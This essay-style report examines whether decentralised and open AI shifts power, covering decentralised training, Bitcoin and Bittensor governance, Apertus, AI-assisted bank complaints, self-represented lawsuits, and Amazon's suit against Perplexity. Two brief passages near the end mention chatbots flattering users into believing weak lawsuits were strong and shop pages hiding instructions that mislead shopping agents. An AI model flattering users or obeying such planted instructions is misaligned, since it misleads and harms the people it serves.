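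Decentralised training could take more power from governments than from large AI companies. Many proposals for controlling AI assume that officials can find large training runs because they happen in large data centres. A developer could split a run among several cloud companies so that each part was too small for the law to require a report. This would make decentralised training harder for a government to capture by law, and harder to stop if the model proved dangerous.

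### What happened to Bitcoin mining

Many decentralised AI projects hope to attract hardware as Bitcoin did, by paying for it with a digital currency. Bitcoin has no central bank. Computers called miners compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error. About every ten minutes, one succeeds, adds the next block of transactions to a public record and receives new bitcoins. In 2009 a person could do this on a home PC.

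Rewards of this kind work like a lottery. There are about 52,560 blocks a year, so a miner with a millionth of the network's computing power would wait 19 years, on average, to win one. Miners therefore joined pools, which combine their members' computing power and divide each reward according to the work each member did. Members get a small, steady income, but in most pools the operator chooses which transactions go into a block. In 2025 two pools, Foundry USA and AntPool, produced roughly half of all blocks.

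A mining pool's share of capacity overstates its operator's power, since members can switch their machines to another pool within minutes. Ownership of the machines is a better measure. In *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (2021), the economists Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar traced payments from the largest pools to their members. They found that the top 10% of miners controlled 90% of mining capacity, and that about 50 miners, or 0.1% of the total, controlled close to half.

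Home PCs became useless for mining cryptocurrency when manufacturers developed chips built only for that purpose. Firms that could buy these chips in bulk and run them where electricity was cheap outcompeted home miners, without any incumbent having to buy or ban anything. A network that pays for AI training will tend to attract the same kind of supplier, because it pays for results and data centres produce them more cheaply than home computers do.

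People can still send bitcoins without anyone's permission, which was one of the founders' aims, even though few of them could profitably mine any. When China, then the largest mining country, banned mining in 2021, the network lost about half of its computing power. Miners elsewhere had replaced it by the end of the year, much as printing suppressed by one government continued under others.

### Who decides in token networks

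The best-known attempt to apply this model to AI is Bittensor, which the former Google engineer Jacob Steeves founded in 2019. As Fortune (2025) describes it, computers compete to do AI work in return for the network's currency, TAO. Bittensor consists of many subnets, each with its own task, and one of them carried out the Covenant run.

Paying for training is harder than paying for Bitcoin mining, because anyone can check a Bitcoin solution almost instantly, but there is no such simple test of whether an update improves a model. On the Covenant run, a program called a validator tested a sample of the updates by measuring how well the model predicted some text before and after each one. It then chose up to 20 updates per round to include. To catch participants who copied someone else's work, it checked whether each participant's update helped more with their assigned text than with other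 text. Whoever controls the validators has a say in who gets paid.

On Bittensor that influence depends on stake, the amount of currency someone has locked up in the network. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) found that the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake in the median subnet, and less than half in only three subnets. Rewards were less concentrated, with the top 1% receiving a median of 24%. The stake figure may be somewhat misleading, since one wallet can hold currency for many customers and one person can own many wallets. Even so, the study concludes that a handful of wallets could together control most subnets.

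Other projects let token holders vote directly on changes. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025), a study of organisations governed this way, reports that most give each token one vote. It lists concentrated ownership and low turnout among the main problems, and each makes the other worse. If holders of only 20% of the tokens take part in a vote, one with just over 10% of all tokens can decide the result alone. Company shareholders vote under much the same rule, which few people would call public control.

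A dispute on Bittensor in April 2026 showed how much can depend on a few people. Covenant AI, which developed Covenant-72B, left the network a month after the model's report. Its founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor's governance "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Three people had to approve upgrades to the network, and Dare said Steeves effectively controlled all three. He also accused Steeves of cutting off payments to Covenant's subnets and selling tokens to put pressure on the company.

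Steeves replied that he could not suspend payments, and that he had sold less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) notes that Steeves did not answer the claim about the three approvers. Dare had his own reasons to blame someone else for the break, and the public evidence does not show who was right about the payments.

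TAO fell by 15% within two hours of the announcement, so people who had earned it by contributing hardware lost money because of a dispute they had no part in. Anyone could keep using the model whatever happened to the network, because Covenant AI had already published its weights under an open licence.

### Models that the public pays for

Governments can also pay for open models. In September 2025 two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips of Alps, a public supercomputer. Unlike Moonshot with K3, they published the training code and the means to reconstruct the data along with the weights. About 40% of the data is in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh.

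By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the larger Apertus model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, 13 times as many as Covenant-72B. This publicly funded project used more compute on a single supercomputer than any of the decentralised training runs described here. It still used only about a hundredth of the frontier compute in Epoch AI's comparison, and Apertus was well behind the best open-weight models of its time.

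The Cosmos Institute pointed out that somebody has to pay for a community project's machines and set its standards. Public money addresses this problem, but it also makes a model depend on budgets and officials' priorities. In the United States, the largest such grant needed a corporate partner. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million to Ai2, the non-profit that makes OLMo, and Nvidia provided slightly more than half. Swiss citizens can question the institutions that decide what Apertus learns, although they do not vote on those decisions. Anyone can take the published model and change it.

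*Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026), written by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen for the Decentralization Research Center, covers every layer of AI, from chips to the rules for using it. It draws on 36 interviews and nearly 30 systems, institutions and standards. It concludes that chipmaking and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist everywhere else and do not need to match the frontier to be useful.

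The training runs support the first half of this claim. The second half is plausible, but the evidence relies heavily on people who build or study the alternatives, and builders wrote three of the case studies. This is good evidence that such systems work but weaker evidence that many people use them. The two exceptions also affect everything else on the map, because a clinic that adapts a model to its own records still needs chips and weights published by someone else.

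## Ordinary people using AI against institutions

Most people will never train a model or adapt one for a clinic. If AI gives them power, it will mostly be by helping them get something that a government, bank, insurer or shop would rather not give them. Researchers have measured this in a few settings. The clearest gain was in complaints to banks, and it came from ordinary commercial chatbots. Dissidents, however, have the strongest need for decentralised AI.

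### Dissidents and private models

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026), Alex Gladstein imagines an activist using an AI assistant to plan the next day's protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company's servers. A government could demand them from the company, or a spy could steal them. A model running on her own laptop doesn't send them to anyone.

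Gladstein adds that closed models usually require a credit card from a trustworthy bank, which excludes billions of people, though free chatbots weaken this point. He also says that nobody can stop a person from downloading a model from a site like Hugging Face. This claim is too strong, because a government can block the site, as China has done, although people can still share copies on memory sticks. A local model offers little protection if the police seize the laptop while it is unlocked.

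For two years Gladstein has worked with the Human Rights Foundation to train activists to use AI. In the past year the foundation has worked with dozens of them, including Srdja Popovic from Serbia and Roya Mahboob from Afghanistan. By telling AI agents what they wanted, activists have made museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and tools for communicating when the internet goes down. Gladstein is describing his own work and has a stake in its success. Small groups that could never have hired programmers can evidently now make software, but these examples don't show that any government gave way to them.

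For now, many dissidents have to give up some privacy or some capability, because local AI can't yet do everything they need. Gladstein calls local AI "the holy grail" but says that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run personal agents. Larger open models need an expensive computer or a hosting company, and a host can read its customers' requests just as OpenAI can. An activist can at least choose a host in a country where her government has little influence.

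### Complaints to banks

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau collects complaints about banks and other financial companies and forwards them to the companies for a response (*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, 2025). In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) ran 1.13 million of these complaints, from March 2015 to March 2024, through a program that detects AI writing. The share that AI had very probably written or edited rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT's release to 9.8% by March 2024.

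Companies gave some form of relief, such as a refund or a corrected record, to 49.3% of the people who sent these complaints after ChatGPT's release, compared with 39.9% of those who had probably written without AI. But the two groups might have differed in other ways, so Shin and colleagues used instrumental variables, as Dittmar did with distance from Mainz. Their instruments were the share of a postcode's homes with internet access and the share of its residents who speak a language other than English at home.

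By this method, using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% range of 4.9 to 8.9. The estimate assumes that these two features of a neighbourhood influenced companies' decisions only through AI use. Consistent with this, neither feature predicted who got relief in 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT. The study also found that people who would otherwise have done worse were more likely to use AI, so it may have reduced inequality between complainants.

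Three experiments with 1,010 people suggest that AI helped by improving how complaints were written. In the first two, ChatGPT edited 20 real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional, without changing the facts. Participants read a mix of edited and original complaints and rated how likely they would be to offer money, on a scale from 1 to 7. Editing raised ratings by about 0.3 points among both the general public and people who had worked in finance. In the third experiment, where the edited and original versions were about the same length, it raised them by 0.17 points. The participants' decisions were hypothetical, but the results are consistent with the evidence from real complaints.

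These gains didn't need decentralised AI. Use rose just after ChatGPT came out, when open models were far behind, and the experiments used ChatGPT for editing. Today a model on a laptop could rewrite such a letter and keep the writer's bank details private.

The gains depended on a public agency passing complaints on, because a well-written letter is less useful if nobody expects the bank to answer it. In April 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the Bureau's staff, which led to a long court fight.

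Some of the advantage may also disappear as more people use AI. If a company's staff treat clear writing as a sign of a serious complaint, a polished letter will no longer stand out once nearly all letters are polished. Shin and colleagues could not observe how companies adapted, and their data end in March 2024.

### Going to court without a lawyer

A lawsuit is a harder test, because the other side usually has a lawyer and a judge has to apply the law. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million US federal civil cases filed in fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.3% of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.9% afterwards. Their share had been rising by less than 0.1 percentage points a year, then rose by about three points a year and reached 22.3% in the last quarter studied.

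To see whether AI was involved, Cohen-Sasson analysed 12,842 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, from two of the categories with the largest increases. The method flags a complaint as probably AI-written if its sentences are unusually even in length, its vocabulary is varied and it uses many words that chatbots favour. Some people wrote this way before chatbots existed, so the analysis subtracts the earlier rate. On that basis, AI accounts for about 13.9% of recent complaints that people wrote freely rather than on a court's form.

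| Complaints written freely since ChatGPT's release | Flagged as AI | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed, of cases that have ended | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, of cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints looked more like a lawyer's work but did worse. The win rates in the last row mean little, since they compare three wins out of 47 with 28 out of 333. The difference in dismissals is more reliable, but many recent cases are still open, and those that have ended probably overrepresent quick failures. The win rates also exclude settlements, which may be what many plaintiffs want.

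Cohen-Sasson suggests several explanations that the data can't distinguish between. A federal complaint must state facts that make the claim plausible, and a chatbot can add citations much more easily than it can find out what happened to the plaintiff. Easier drafting may also lead people to file weaker cases. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so some people may have sued because a chatbot told them a weak case was strong.

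More people may still win, because if the number of cases rises by half and the chance of winning stays the same, the number of winners rises by half too. Some plaintiffs also value being heard even if they lose. But the increase in cases doesn't seem to come mainly from the poorest people, because the share of self-represented plaintiffs who had their court fees waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

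Cohen-Sasson could not see which tools people used. The share of flagged complaints closely tracked the number of weekly ChatGPT users, but any two things that grew steadily over those three years would show a similar pattern. There is no sign that these plaintiffs needed open-weight models. A local model would keep their drafts off a company's servers, which could matter in a case against an AI company or if the other side demanded the chat records.

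### Insurance appeals

American health insurance may offer more room for improvement, because so few patients appeal. KFF, a health research group, found that insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, denied about 73 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of these denials, and insurers reversed about 44% of those appealed.

If patients appealed another 1% of refusals and succeeded as often, about 320,000 more would be overturned each year. The true number would probably be lower, because the people who already appeal are likely to have better cases, and many refusals concern duplicate bills or missing paperwork. The evidence from federal courts is also a reason to expect weaker cases as appeals become easier to write.

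Shin and colleagues mention insurance appeals as a similar situation but did not study them, so their 6.9-point figure can't be applied here. An appeal often depends on medical evidence that better wording can't supply. But a chatbot can explain why the insurer refused, find the relevant part of the policy and list what the patient should request from the doctor. Any capable model, open or closed, can do this, but a patient who doesn't want a company to see their medical records has a good reason to prefer a local one.

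### When the institution uses AI too

AI can also make it cheaper for an institution to reject a complaint. Suppose a customer disputes a $40 fee, and investigating would cost the bank $50 in staff time. The bank saves money by refunding the fee. If AI cuts the cost of investigating and writing a firm refusal to $1, the bank no longer has that reason to refund her. The customer then loses bargaining power, even if her own chatbot helps her write a much better letter.

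Patients have challenged insurers over automated decisions. In 2023 families sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used a faulty algorithm to cut off elderly patients' care. The company denied that the algorithm made coverage decisions.

An AI system that judges complaints might be at least as sensitive to their wording as human staff. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) investigates this for complaints to banks, using a model to rate features of each complaint, such as how much financial harm it described and how clearly it alleged an error, but not whether it was justified. If wording matters to such systems, people will have to learn what each bank's system responds to, and the bank can change the system at any time. Shin and colleagues suggest that regulators audit whether companies treat complaints with similar facts alike, which would also help people who write without AI.

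Courts can't adapt as quickly as the people who use them. Cohen-Sasson points out that anyone can start using a chatbot in a day, while a court must follow purchasing rules and ethical standards and make sure the system is reliable. Since 2023, some American judges have required people to disclose their use of AI or certify that they checked its output, after lawyers cited cases that chatbots had invented.

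Requiring people to check citations is fair, because anyone with access to the cases can do it. Higher fees or limits on the number of filings would most hurt the people cheap drafting was supposed to help. Cohen-Sasson opposes banning people without lawyers from using AI, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce, and prefers staff training and better procedures for sorting cases.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

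A shop can respond to customers' AI by blocking it. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop for customers. Amazon sued Perplexity in California in November 2025 over the assistant's use of customers' accounts (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that threatened Amazon's income from advertising and from persuading customers to buy more, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

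Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Both concern access to a computer without permission, so the case depended on whether the customer or Perplexity was accessing Amazon's computers. Customers may log in to their own accounts, but Amazon had told Perplexity by letter to stop. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon and destroy the data they had obtained. She followed an earlier case, Power Ventures, in which Facebook had withdrawn a company's permission by letter even though users had agreed to let the company in. The appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case.

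On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the order. The judges concluded in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim because it was the customer who was accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. They also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The ACLU, a civil liberties group, and the Knight First Amendment Institute had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

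Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. This was a victory for Perplexity and for customers who like its assistant, but it concerned only a temporary order and two anti-hacking laws, and it did not require Amazon to admit anyone's agent.

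Eleven days later, Amazon filed a revised complaint that relies more on contract law. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* had expected companies to turn to their terms of service after the August ruling. The suit continued after the new filing.

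Contract law could be worse for customers. If they are the ones accessing Amazon, it could close their accounts for breaking the terms they agreed to. A person with years of purchases, subscriptions and e-books in one account might stop using an agent rather than risk losing the account.

Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, on 20 September. Customers who sent Muse to the site saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's conditions. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and seemed to collect customers' login details. Meta had already said Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon wants agents to operate openly and respect a shop's decision to refuse them. It compares agents with food delivery apps that take orders for restaurants.

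Shops have legitimate reasons to know when software is placing an order, such as preventing fraud, but an agent that identifies itself is easy to block. Amazon's complaint that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages suggests another motive, since these pages influence what people buy. Bell similarly protected its business by refusing to connect its lines with those of competing telephone companies.

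### Agents that serve their users

Perplexity's agent isn't local AI, and the company's interests can differ from the user's. According to the appeals court's opinion, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. A browser that can shop for someone can therefore collect a lot of information about them. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 30 November 2026) reports on a suit over whether Comet's control for access to browsing history works, though the claim is only an allegation.

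Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, had warned about this kind of conflict. They distinguish "platform agents", which act for the company that controls them, from "agent advocates", which act only for the user. A platform agent might recommend products from companies that pay for advertising. After years of handling someone's messages and purchases, it would also hold so much information about them that switching would mean starting again with an agent that had none of it.

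An agent advocate would work more like a lawyer. It could run on the user's own machine or in an encrypted private cloud, compare shops, block tracking and move the user's data to a better service. Kapoor and colleagues think agents could also do some of the tedious work of organising users, who rarely act together against a platform because it takes too much effort. This would address a weakness in the case for decentralised AI, which is that running a model on a laptop doesn't organise people.

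Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to win by default. Large platforms already have the users, the data and the money, and they can buy or obstruct smaller developers. To prevent this, Kapoor and colleagues want governments to fund open models and affordable compute, because they thought in 2025 that good agents would not run on personal devices for some time. They also want common standards so that agents can work with different services, and they want competition regulators to stop platforms from blocking users' agents. The European Commission's order that Google open Android functions to competing assistants is a step in this direction.

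The dispute over Muse complicates the last proposal. Requiring Amazon to admit every agent would help a small developer with a loyal agent, but it would also help Meta, another large platform, learn what people buy. Kapoor and colleagues also propose credentials for agents, which could include a certified duty to act in the user's interest. Regulators could require shops to admit agents that meet this standard, but they would then have to keep the body issuing the credentials from becoming another chokepoint.

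Keeping an agent loyal to its user is also a technical problem. An agent can misunderstand its user, or a shop's page can contain hidden instructions that mislead it. Open weights let experts inspect and test a model, but nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will act in its user's interest. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that a company that starts out serving users may later stop doing so. Users who run a model on their own machines could at least keep the old version.

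Running the agent locally would also strengthen a user's position in a case like Amazon's. The agent would work inside the customer's own browser and send no screenshots to another company, so it would be even clearer that the customer was the one accessing the site. But Amazon's terms would still bind the customer, and Amazon could still block an agent it detected.

### Employees' share of American income

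The share of US gross domestic income that goes to employees' pay and benefits has fallen to roughly half, which is low compared with most of the record since 1929. Gross domestic income is everything people and companies earn from production in the country, including profits, rent and interest.

The low share can't by itself show what AI has done, because it began to fall, with interruptions, around 1970, long before chatbots. It can also fall while pay rises. If employees earn $50 of every $100 of total income, and their pay then grows by 3% while total income grows by 4%, they earn $51.50 out of $104, or 49.5%.

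AI could have lowered employees' share of income without replacing any workers, because the data-centre boom has greatly increased the profits of companies such as Nvidia. Interest rates, rents and taxes also affect the share. The figure also doesn't match the division between ordinary people and the powerful, since it counts a chief executive's salary as employee pay but leaves out a self-employed plumber's earnings.

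A better test would compare pay in firms that adopted AI early with pay in similar firms that adopted it later. To learn anything about decentralised AI, researchers would also need to know which firms used open models, and whether employees or owners kept the savings.
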